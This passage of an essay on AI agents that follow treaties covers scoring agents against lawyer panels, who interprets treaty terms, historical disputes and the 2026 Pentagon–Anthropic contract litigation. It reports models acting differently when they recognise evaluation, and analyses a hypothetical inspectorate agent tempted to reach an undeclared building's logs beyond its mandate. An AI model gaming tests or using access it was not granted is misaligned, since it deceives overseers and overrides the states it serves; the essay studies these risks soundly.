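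The panel's disagreement limits how well any agent can score. Suppose 6 of the panel's 20 lawyers think a drifting glider breaches the ban on vessels in the bay and the other 14 think it does not. An agent that sides with the majority agrees with 70 percent of the panel, which is the highest score possible. Two lawyers picked at random from the panel agree only 56 percent of the time. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that its agent agrees with lawyers more than they agree with one another, even if the agent had only chosen the more popular answer.

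It is more informative to ask the agent what share of competent lawyers would find a breach. If *p* is its estimate and *x* is the panel's actual share, its error on that case is

(*p* − *x*)²

The table applies this to three cases from the bay, with invented figures.

| Case | Lawyers who find a breach | First agent's estimate | Second agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warship anchors in the bay | 19 of 20 | 95% | 85% |
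| A robot crawls along the seabed and tears up spawning grounds | 12 of 20 | 95% | 65% |
| A glider drifts in | 6 of 20 | 5% | 40% |
| Average error | | 0.062 | 0.008 |

Both agents side with the majority every time, so a test that scored only their verdicts would give them the same score. But the first agent treats every case as plain. If the parties had told their agents to refuse whenever the risk of breach exceeded 10 percent, the first agent would send the glider in, although nearly a third of the lawyers consider that a breach. The second agent would hold the glider back.

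The panel has no authority to settle what the treaty means, and a tribunal might later agree with the six lawyers. That wouldn't show the second agent had made a mistake, just as rain doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give it a 40 percent chance. But if tribunals sided with such minorities much more or less often than the panel's votes implied, the parties would have reason to replace the panel.

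### Testing the agent at work

A good score on written questions may not predict how a model performs in real operations. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a military test has to cover the model together with its data, its users, the chain of command and the pace of work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to approve a target from a list of 37,000. A model's explanation of its doubts gives little protection if the officer has no time to read it. Testers should therefore run some cases as simulated missions, with real officials and realistic deadlines, and record the outcome as well as the agent's advice.

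They should also run every case twice, with the two states' roles exchanged. If an agent advising its own government estimates a 20 percent chance that sending the glider in would be a breach, its estimate should be about the same when the neighbour sends one. A gap between the two figures would measure bias without anyone having to decide which reading is correct.

The hardest problem is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which models adjusted their behaviour during evaluation, and proposes a benchmark to detect agents that obey the law only in some settings. Inspectors could supplement this after deployment by comparing an agent's refusals in the test with its refusals in similar real cases. A sharp drop would be a warning. But inspectors would need access to records of real operations, and treaty-following AI was supposed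 to reduce that kind of exposure.

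## Who decides what the treaty means

A panel of lawyers can show that a case is open, but it has no power to decide it. If two states' agents disagree about whether a drifting glider is a "vessel", each government will still act on some reading that night, so the parties need to agree in advance whose reading counts. They could let each agent follow its own best reading, or any defensible reading that favours its government. They could tell the agents to predict what a tribunal would hold. Or they could set up a body whose rulings both sides' agents must follow.

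### Four answers about one glider

Suppose a government wants to send a glider into the closed bay to measure the water temperature. Its agent applies the Vienna rules and estimates a 60 percent probability that a glider is a vessel. The treaty's arbitral tribunal has twice been lenient about drifting instruments, so the agent estimates only a 25 percent chance that the tribunal would find a breach.

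An agent that follows its own best reading keeps the glider out. This method is fast, works in secret operations and needs no institutions. But the neighbouring state agreed to a treaty, not to a particular model's judgement. If the developer releases a new version that puts the probability at 45 percent, the bay opens to gliders even though neither government has decided anything.

An agent allowed to use any defensible reading sends the glider in, because many competent lawyers would argue that it is not a vessel. The principled case for this method is that a state gives up only the freedom it has clearly agreed to give up. However, the neighbour's agent can do the same, reading "vessel" narrowly for its own gliders and broadly for everyone else's. The parties could limit this by holding each state to the readings its agents rely on. A government that sends gliders in would then have to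 let its neighbour's in, but this helps only if both states have gliders.

If the agent predicts how a tribunal would rule, it sends the glider in when the parties have told it to follow the more likely ruling, and keeps it out when they accept at most a 10 percent risk of breach. Prediction gives both sides' agents the same target. But most treaties have no tribunal with past rulings to learn from, and a government could change every agent's behaviour by getting sympathetic arbitrators appointed.

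Hart's example of a game with an official scorer shows another weakness of prediction. The scorer's decisions are final, but the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule, and the players can see when a decision is wrong. If the score were whatever the scorer decided, they would be playing a different game. An agent that only predicts rulings treats the treaty as meaning whatever the tribunal decides, so it has no basis for telling its government that the tribunal has made a mistake.

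Only a ruling from a designated body binds both states. The parties have to create the body, keep it staffed, wait for its answer and obey it. The bodies governments have tried vary widely in strength.

### A commission that needed both sides to agree

The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission to consider, among other things, situations that either side might find ambiguous. Each government appointed a commissioner and staff, and the two sides met in private at least twice a year. The commission had no judge and took no votes, so it could settle a question only if both governments agreed on the answer.

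This worked for some unclear terms. The treaty forbade testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. In the 1970s American officials complained that the Soviet Union was running an air-defence radar during missile tests. The Soviet Union soon stopped, and in 1978 the two commissioners signed a statement on what the phrase covered. Privacy probably helped, since each side could change its behaviour without publicly admitting it had been wrong.

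The commission failed when one side had something to hide. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which one of the agreed statements permitted. The Americans raised the matter in the commission for years without result. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

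Even a reading that both delegations accept may never take effect. From 1993, the commission worked to distinguish the defences that the treaty limited from those against shorter-range missiles. The governments signed agreed statements in 1997, but President Bill Clinton never submitted them to the Senate, and they never took effect.

AI agents could make a commission of this kind much faster. Each side's agents could send it doubtful cases every day, with the competing readings attached, instead of waiting for the next session, and officials could approve the easy answers within hours. That would have clarified the meaning of "ABM mode" sooner, but it would have done little about Krasnoyarsk, where the delay came from a government that did not want an answer.

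### A court that ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave its members much less control over rulings. From 1995, a state that lost a trade dispute before a panel could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard cases in groups of three. Its rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winning state, voted to reject them, so the losing state had no veto. The Appellate Body decided more than a hundred appeals.

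The United States came to believe that the Appellate Body was adding obligations that governments had never accepted. It also objected that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline and treated its past rulings as precedents. One long dispute was over "zeroing", an American method of calculating how far below its home price a foreign company was selling. The method counted sales below the home price but scored sales above it as zero, so the higher-priced sales could not offset the lower-priced ones and the tariff was higher.

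The WTO agreement that governs these tariffs contains a version of the "any defensible reading" rule. If a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, a panel must accept a national authority's measure that rests on one of them. The Appellate Body nevertheless ruled against zeroing repeatedly and never accepted that the text permitted it. American officials thought the judges had nullified a clause that US negotiators had fought for. Defenders of the rulings replied that the same clause requires panels to apply the customary rules of interpretation first, and that these usually leave only one permissible reading. The two sides therefore disagreed about how often those rules leave more than one.

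The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which it could do because appointments require consensus. In December 2019 the number of members fell below the three needed to hear an appeal, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since. A state that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the panel's ruling doesn't take effect while the appeal waits indefinitely. The European Union, China and other WTO members set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only those that join.

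This history leaves drafters with an awkward choice. Either party can block a finding of breach if the body needs both parties' consent for each ruling, but a body that can rule against a party gives that party a reason to disable it. Drafters can make disabling it harder by having a sitting member stay until a successor arrives or letting a neutral official fill a vacancy after 60 days. They should also tell the agents what to do if the body stops working. Otherwise, an agent instructed to predict the body's rulings would keep doing so after the body had stopped issuing them. The agents could keep following the last rulings and take the more restrictive reading in new cases, so that neither government would gain much from a vacancy.

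### An agent that reads its own mandate

The agents discussed so far have had to decide what a treaty forbids. States might also use agents to enforce a treaty, for example by monitoring data centres for an international inspectorate. Such an agent must also decide how far its own powers extend. If it reads its mandate broadly, it gains power over a state that may never have agreed to that, whereas an agent that reads a prohibition broadly refuses more of its own government's orders.

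In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice considered who judges the limits of an international body's powers. The United Nations had sent peacekeepers to the Suez Canal region in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay some of the costs. One objection was that the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, had taken over work that the Charter reserves for the Security Council. The Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which all members must share.

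In its 1962 Certain Expenses opinion, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five that the costs of UN peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East were "expenses of the Organization" under the UN Charter. The Charter requires questions that need "action" to be referred to the Security Council, but the judges read "action" to mean coercive measures, which excluded peacekeeping done with the host country's consent. They also presumed that the UN acts within its powers when it takes a step appropriate to one of its stated purposes. National legal systems often have a procedure for reviewing official acts, but the Charter's drafters had rejected a proposal to give the Court the final word on what the Charter means. The Court concluded that each UN organ must therefore, "in the first place at least", determine its own jurisdiction.

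Judge Bohdan Winiarski dissented, arguing that the Charter states its purposes in very wide terms and that pursuing one of them does not make an act lawful. The Court's opinion was only advisory, and neither France nor the Soviet Union gave way. Under the Charter, a member two years behind with its payments can lose its vote in the Assembly. To avoid a confrontation over this penalty, the Assembly held most of its 1964–65 session without formal votes, and the United States then stopped insisting on it.

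Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations and gives the inspectorate's agent access to "the records of each declared facility". It also lets the agent "take measures necessary to preserve evidence". At one data centre, the logs record a run of 7 × 10²³ operations, which is lawful. But the site uses twice as much electricity as the declared hall needs, and a cable leads to an undeclared building across the road. If that building did an equal share of the same run, the run totalled 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit. The agent finds that it can reach the second building's logs through the cable.

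The text does not settle whether the building is part of the "facility", or whether copying its logs "preserves" evidence or gathers new evidence. Under the presumption in *Certain Expenses*, the agent would enter the building, because checking the logs clearly serves the treaty's purpose. But that presumption protected decisions that member states had made by voting. A state that objected could also refuse to pay, as two did. The states have not voted on the agent's decision, and a government cannot take back logs that the agent has already copied.

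The parties would do better to have the agent stay within its undisputed powers. It would save the records it already holds, leave the cable alone and ask the state to admit inspectors to the building. At the same time, it would send the inspectorate's governing council the question, the electricity figures and both readings of the treaty, with a 24-hour deadline. The state might delete the logs in the meantime. To discourage this, the treaty could let the council presume a breach if records disappear after a request.

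A state may still refuse inspectors entry after the proper body has ruled in their favor. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex. North Korea said they were military sites that inspectors had no right to enter. The agency's board of governors backed the request, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But because the board had backed the request, other governments discussed North Korea's refusal. If an AI agent had gained access through a network cable, they might have discussed the agent's conduct instead.

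When an agent that enforces a treaty is unsure what it may do to a state, it should therefore default to reading its powers narrowly and asking.

### Questions that close without a decision

When agents interpret a treaty thousands of times a day, they may settle its open questions without anybody noticing. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this ambiguity collapse. It happens when a language model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle the matter. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book.

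People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. A model is cheap to use and always available, so any tendency it has affects a great many cases. Users often accept its confident answer as final, though they might have argued with a colleague who gave the same one. And an institution's decision usually comes with a procedure, a named author and some way to appeal, all of which a model's answer lacks. The researchers accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. They object when the choice causes harm, such as breaking up a coalition that held together because a term stayed open.

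Treaties are especially exposed to that harm. Suppose the two states with the bay later agree to let in vessels with "peaceful purposes", and both sign because each can explain the phrase to its own public. If their agents then classify 2,000 seabed surveys as peaceful, one government may find the question settled against it without ever having argued it. But leaving the question open can cause a naval incident, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that vague wording may win less support than diplomats believe.

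The parties can keep track of such questions with little effort. Each agent would mark its decisions as settled or open and record the reading it used. Software would then group the open decisions by the question they raise. A thousand doubtful actions in a month may involve only a dozen distinct questions, few enough for two foreign ministries to discuss. This depends on the agents recognising doubt, which they often fail to do.

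### Forged practice and practice made by machines

Subsequent practice can change how a treaty applies, so a government has a reason to fake it. States have brought doubtful documents to court before. In a dispute with Bahrain over islands and sea boundaries, Qatar gave the International Court of Justice 82 documents that Bahrain challenged as forgeries in 1997. About a year later, Qatar said it would no longer rely on them. Bahrain knew which documents to examine and had the experts and time to do it.

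An agent about to act has none of these advantages, and a government with modern AI could produce thousands of consistent patrol logs and diplomatic letters in an afternoon. Faking silence is even easier. To make it look as if its neighbour accepted its gliders, a state only has to leave the neighbour's protests out of the file, and checking the remaining documents won't reveal the omission.

The parties could tell their agents to rely only on practice recorded in a joint register, where both governments digitally sign each entry and either can lodge an objection. A forger would then have to steal a signing key. But a state can refuse to sign for practice it has in fact accepted, so agents would miss some genuine agreement. Lawyers could still use the unsigned evidence before a tribunal.

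Agents can also create misleading practice just by acting, without forging anything. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that international law should treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deploys it. This is sensible, because otherwise a government could blame its software for every breach. But if a state is responsible when its agent's act breaches the treaty, it will find it harder to deny that the act also shows how it understands the treaty.

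Suppose the first agents are instructed to follow the likelier reading of the treaty. They think it 55 percent likely that the treaty allows gliders to enter, so they send in 100. Their successors find 100 entries and no protests, and raise the figure to 80 percent, although nothing has changed except the agents' own conduct. Practice counts only when it shows the parties' agreement, so a court would ask whether either government knew about the gliders, but an agent that merely counts entries would not. The parties could block this feedback loop with a clause that no agent's act is evidence of the treaty's meaning until a named official has endorsed the reading behind it.

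### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

The closest real dispute over who interprets the limits on a government's AI arose in American contract law. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). He also told it to use models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

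Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk".

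That evening OpenAI reached its own agreement. Its published terms let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and tie the limits on weapons and surveillance to existing laws and department policies. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". After public criticism, OpenAI announced extra wording on 2 March. Under this wording, printed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the department understands this to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data.

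Critics soon showed how a government lawyer might read these words. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* examined the February version. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, on the March version. Carson thought the new text was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, and then took the role of an "evil" department lawyer looking for ways around it.

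| Wording | Reading that would free the government | Who pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| "unconstrained monitoring" (February) | Monitoring under any constraint at all is allowed | Transformer |
| "private information" (February) | Data that brokers sell openly is not private | Transformer |
| "intentionally" (March) | Results about individuals that turn up during a broader task do not count | Tillipman |
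| "surveillance" (March) | The word has its narrow meaning from intelligence law, which leaves out analysis of purchased data | Carson |
| "tracking" and "monitoring" (March) | Both must continue over time, so a single search is neither | Carson |

Each of these readings is defensible and favours one side, so a promise may do little to restrain a party that is free to choose among them. The weapons clause has a similar gap. It relies on a department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out, the directive does not define "appropriate", and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. *All Lawful Use*, whose guest authors consulted a national security lawyer, calls this a highly unusual interpretation of the published text.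 The disagreement is over whether terms keep their original meaning or follow later changes, the same question that the judges faced with "comercio".

OpenAI relies less on the wording than on its "safety stack", the filters and other software that screen what its models do. The models run only on cloud servers, and the company says it keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, asks which provision controls if a safeguard blocks a lawful use. The answer depends on unpublished parts of the contract. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's order suggests the department's answer, since it treats a vendor's technical limits as obstacles too.

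The contract lets the government decide what is lawful at the moment of use, and a company that disagrees must usually seek a remedy afterwards. With a filter, the developer's reading applies immediately, and it is the government that has to complain afterwards. A treaty-following agent built on a commercial model would have the same problem of whose reading applies first, with a foreign state as a third interested party.

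### The government's case and the companies'

The government argues that decisions about military force belong to officials who answer to the president, Congress and the courts. It says that a company does not answer to them in the same way, and that a commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask a supplier what it thinks its terms mean. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called for permission in real time. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation.

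This argument persuaded two of three appeal judges. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Together with the dispute over the operation, this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority held on 25 September that the department had ample support for treating the product as a security risk.

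Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. It accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. OpenAI took the contract but told the government that it opposed the designation.

The California court had ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that the company could not see what the department asked Claude or alter a model once it was in use. The refusals the government cited came from a health agency using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had also confirmed that it did not object to the operation. The judge concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

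The two rulings concern separate designations under different statutes. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" and adds the words "otherwise manipulate". But both courts were deciding whether a supplier that insists on limits is a "supply chain risk", a term Congress probably wrote with hostile foreign companies in mind.

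The litigation is unfinished. On 3 September, Michael insisted that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

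All of this is domestic law, and a treaty dispute would differ in important ways. Courts had power over both parties, yet the first final judgment still took six months. Neither ruling depended on whether a particular use of AI was lawful, or on which clause prevails when a safeguard blocks that use. Anthropic's limits were a supplier's own policy, whereas a treaty's limits are promises the government has made to another state.

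An "all lawful purposes" clause could still undermine a treaty-following agent. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in American courts. Government lawyers could argue that breaking such a treaty is still a "lawful purpose" under the contract, and that an agent that refuses is defective. The appeals court's concern about a model that might not perform would apply to any agent built to refuse. A state that wants its treaty partners to rely on such agents would therefore need a domestic law requiring its departments to buy them and forbidding officials to remove the refusals.
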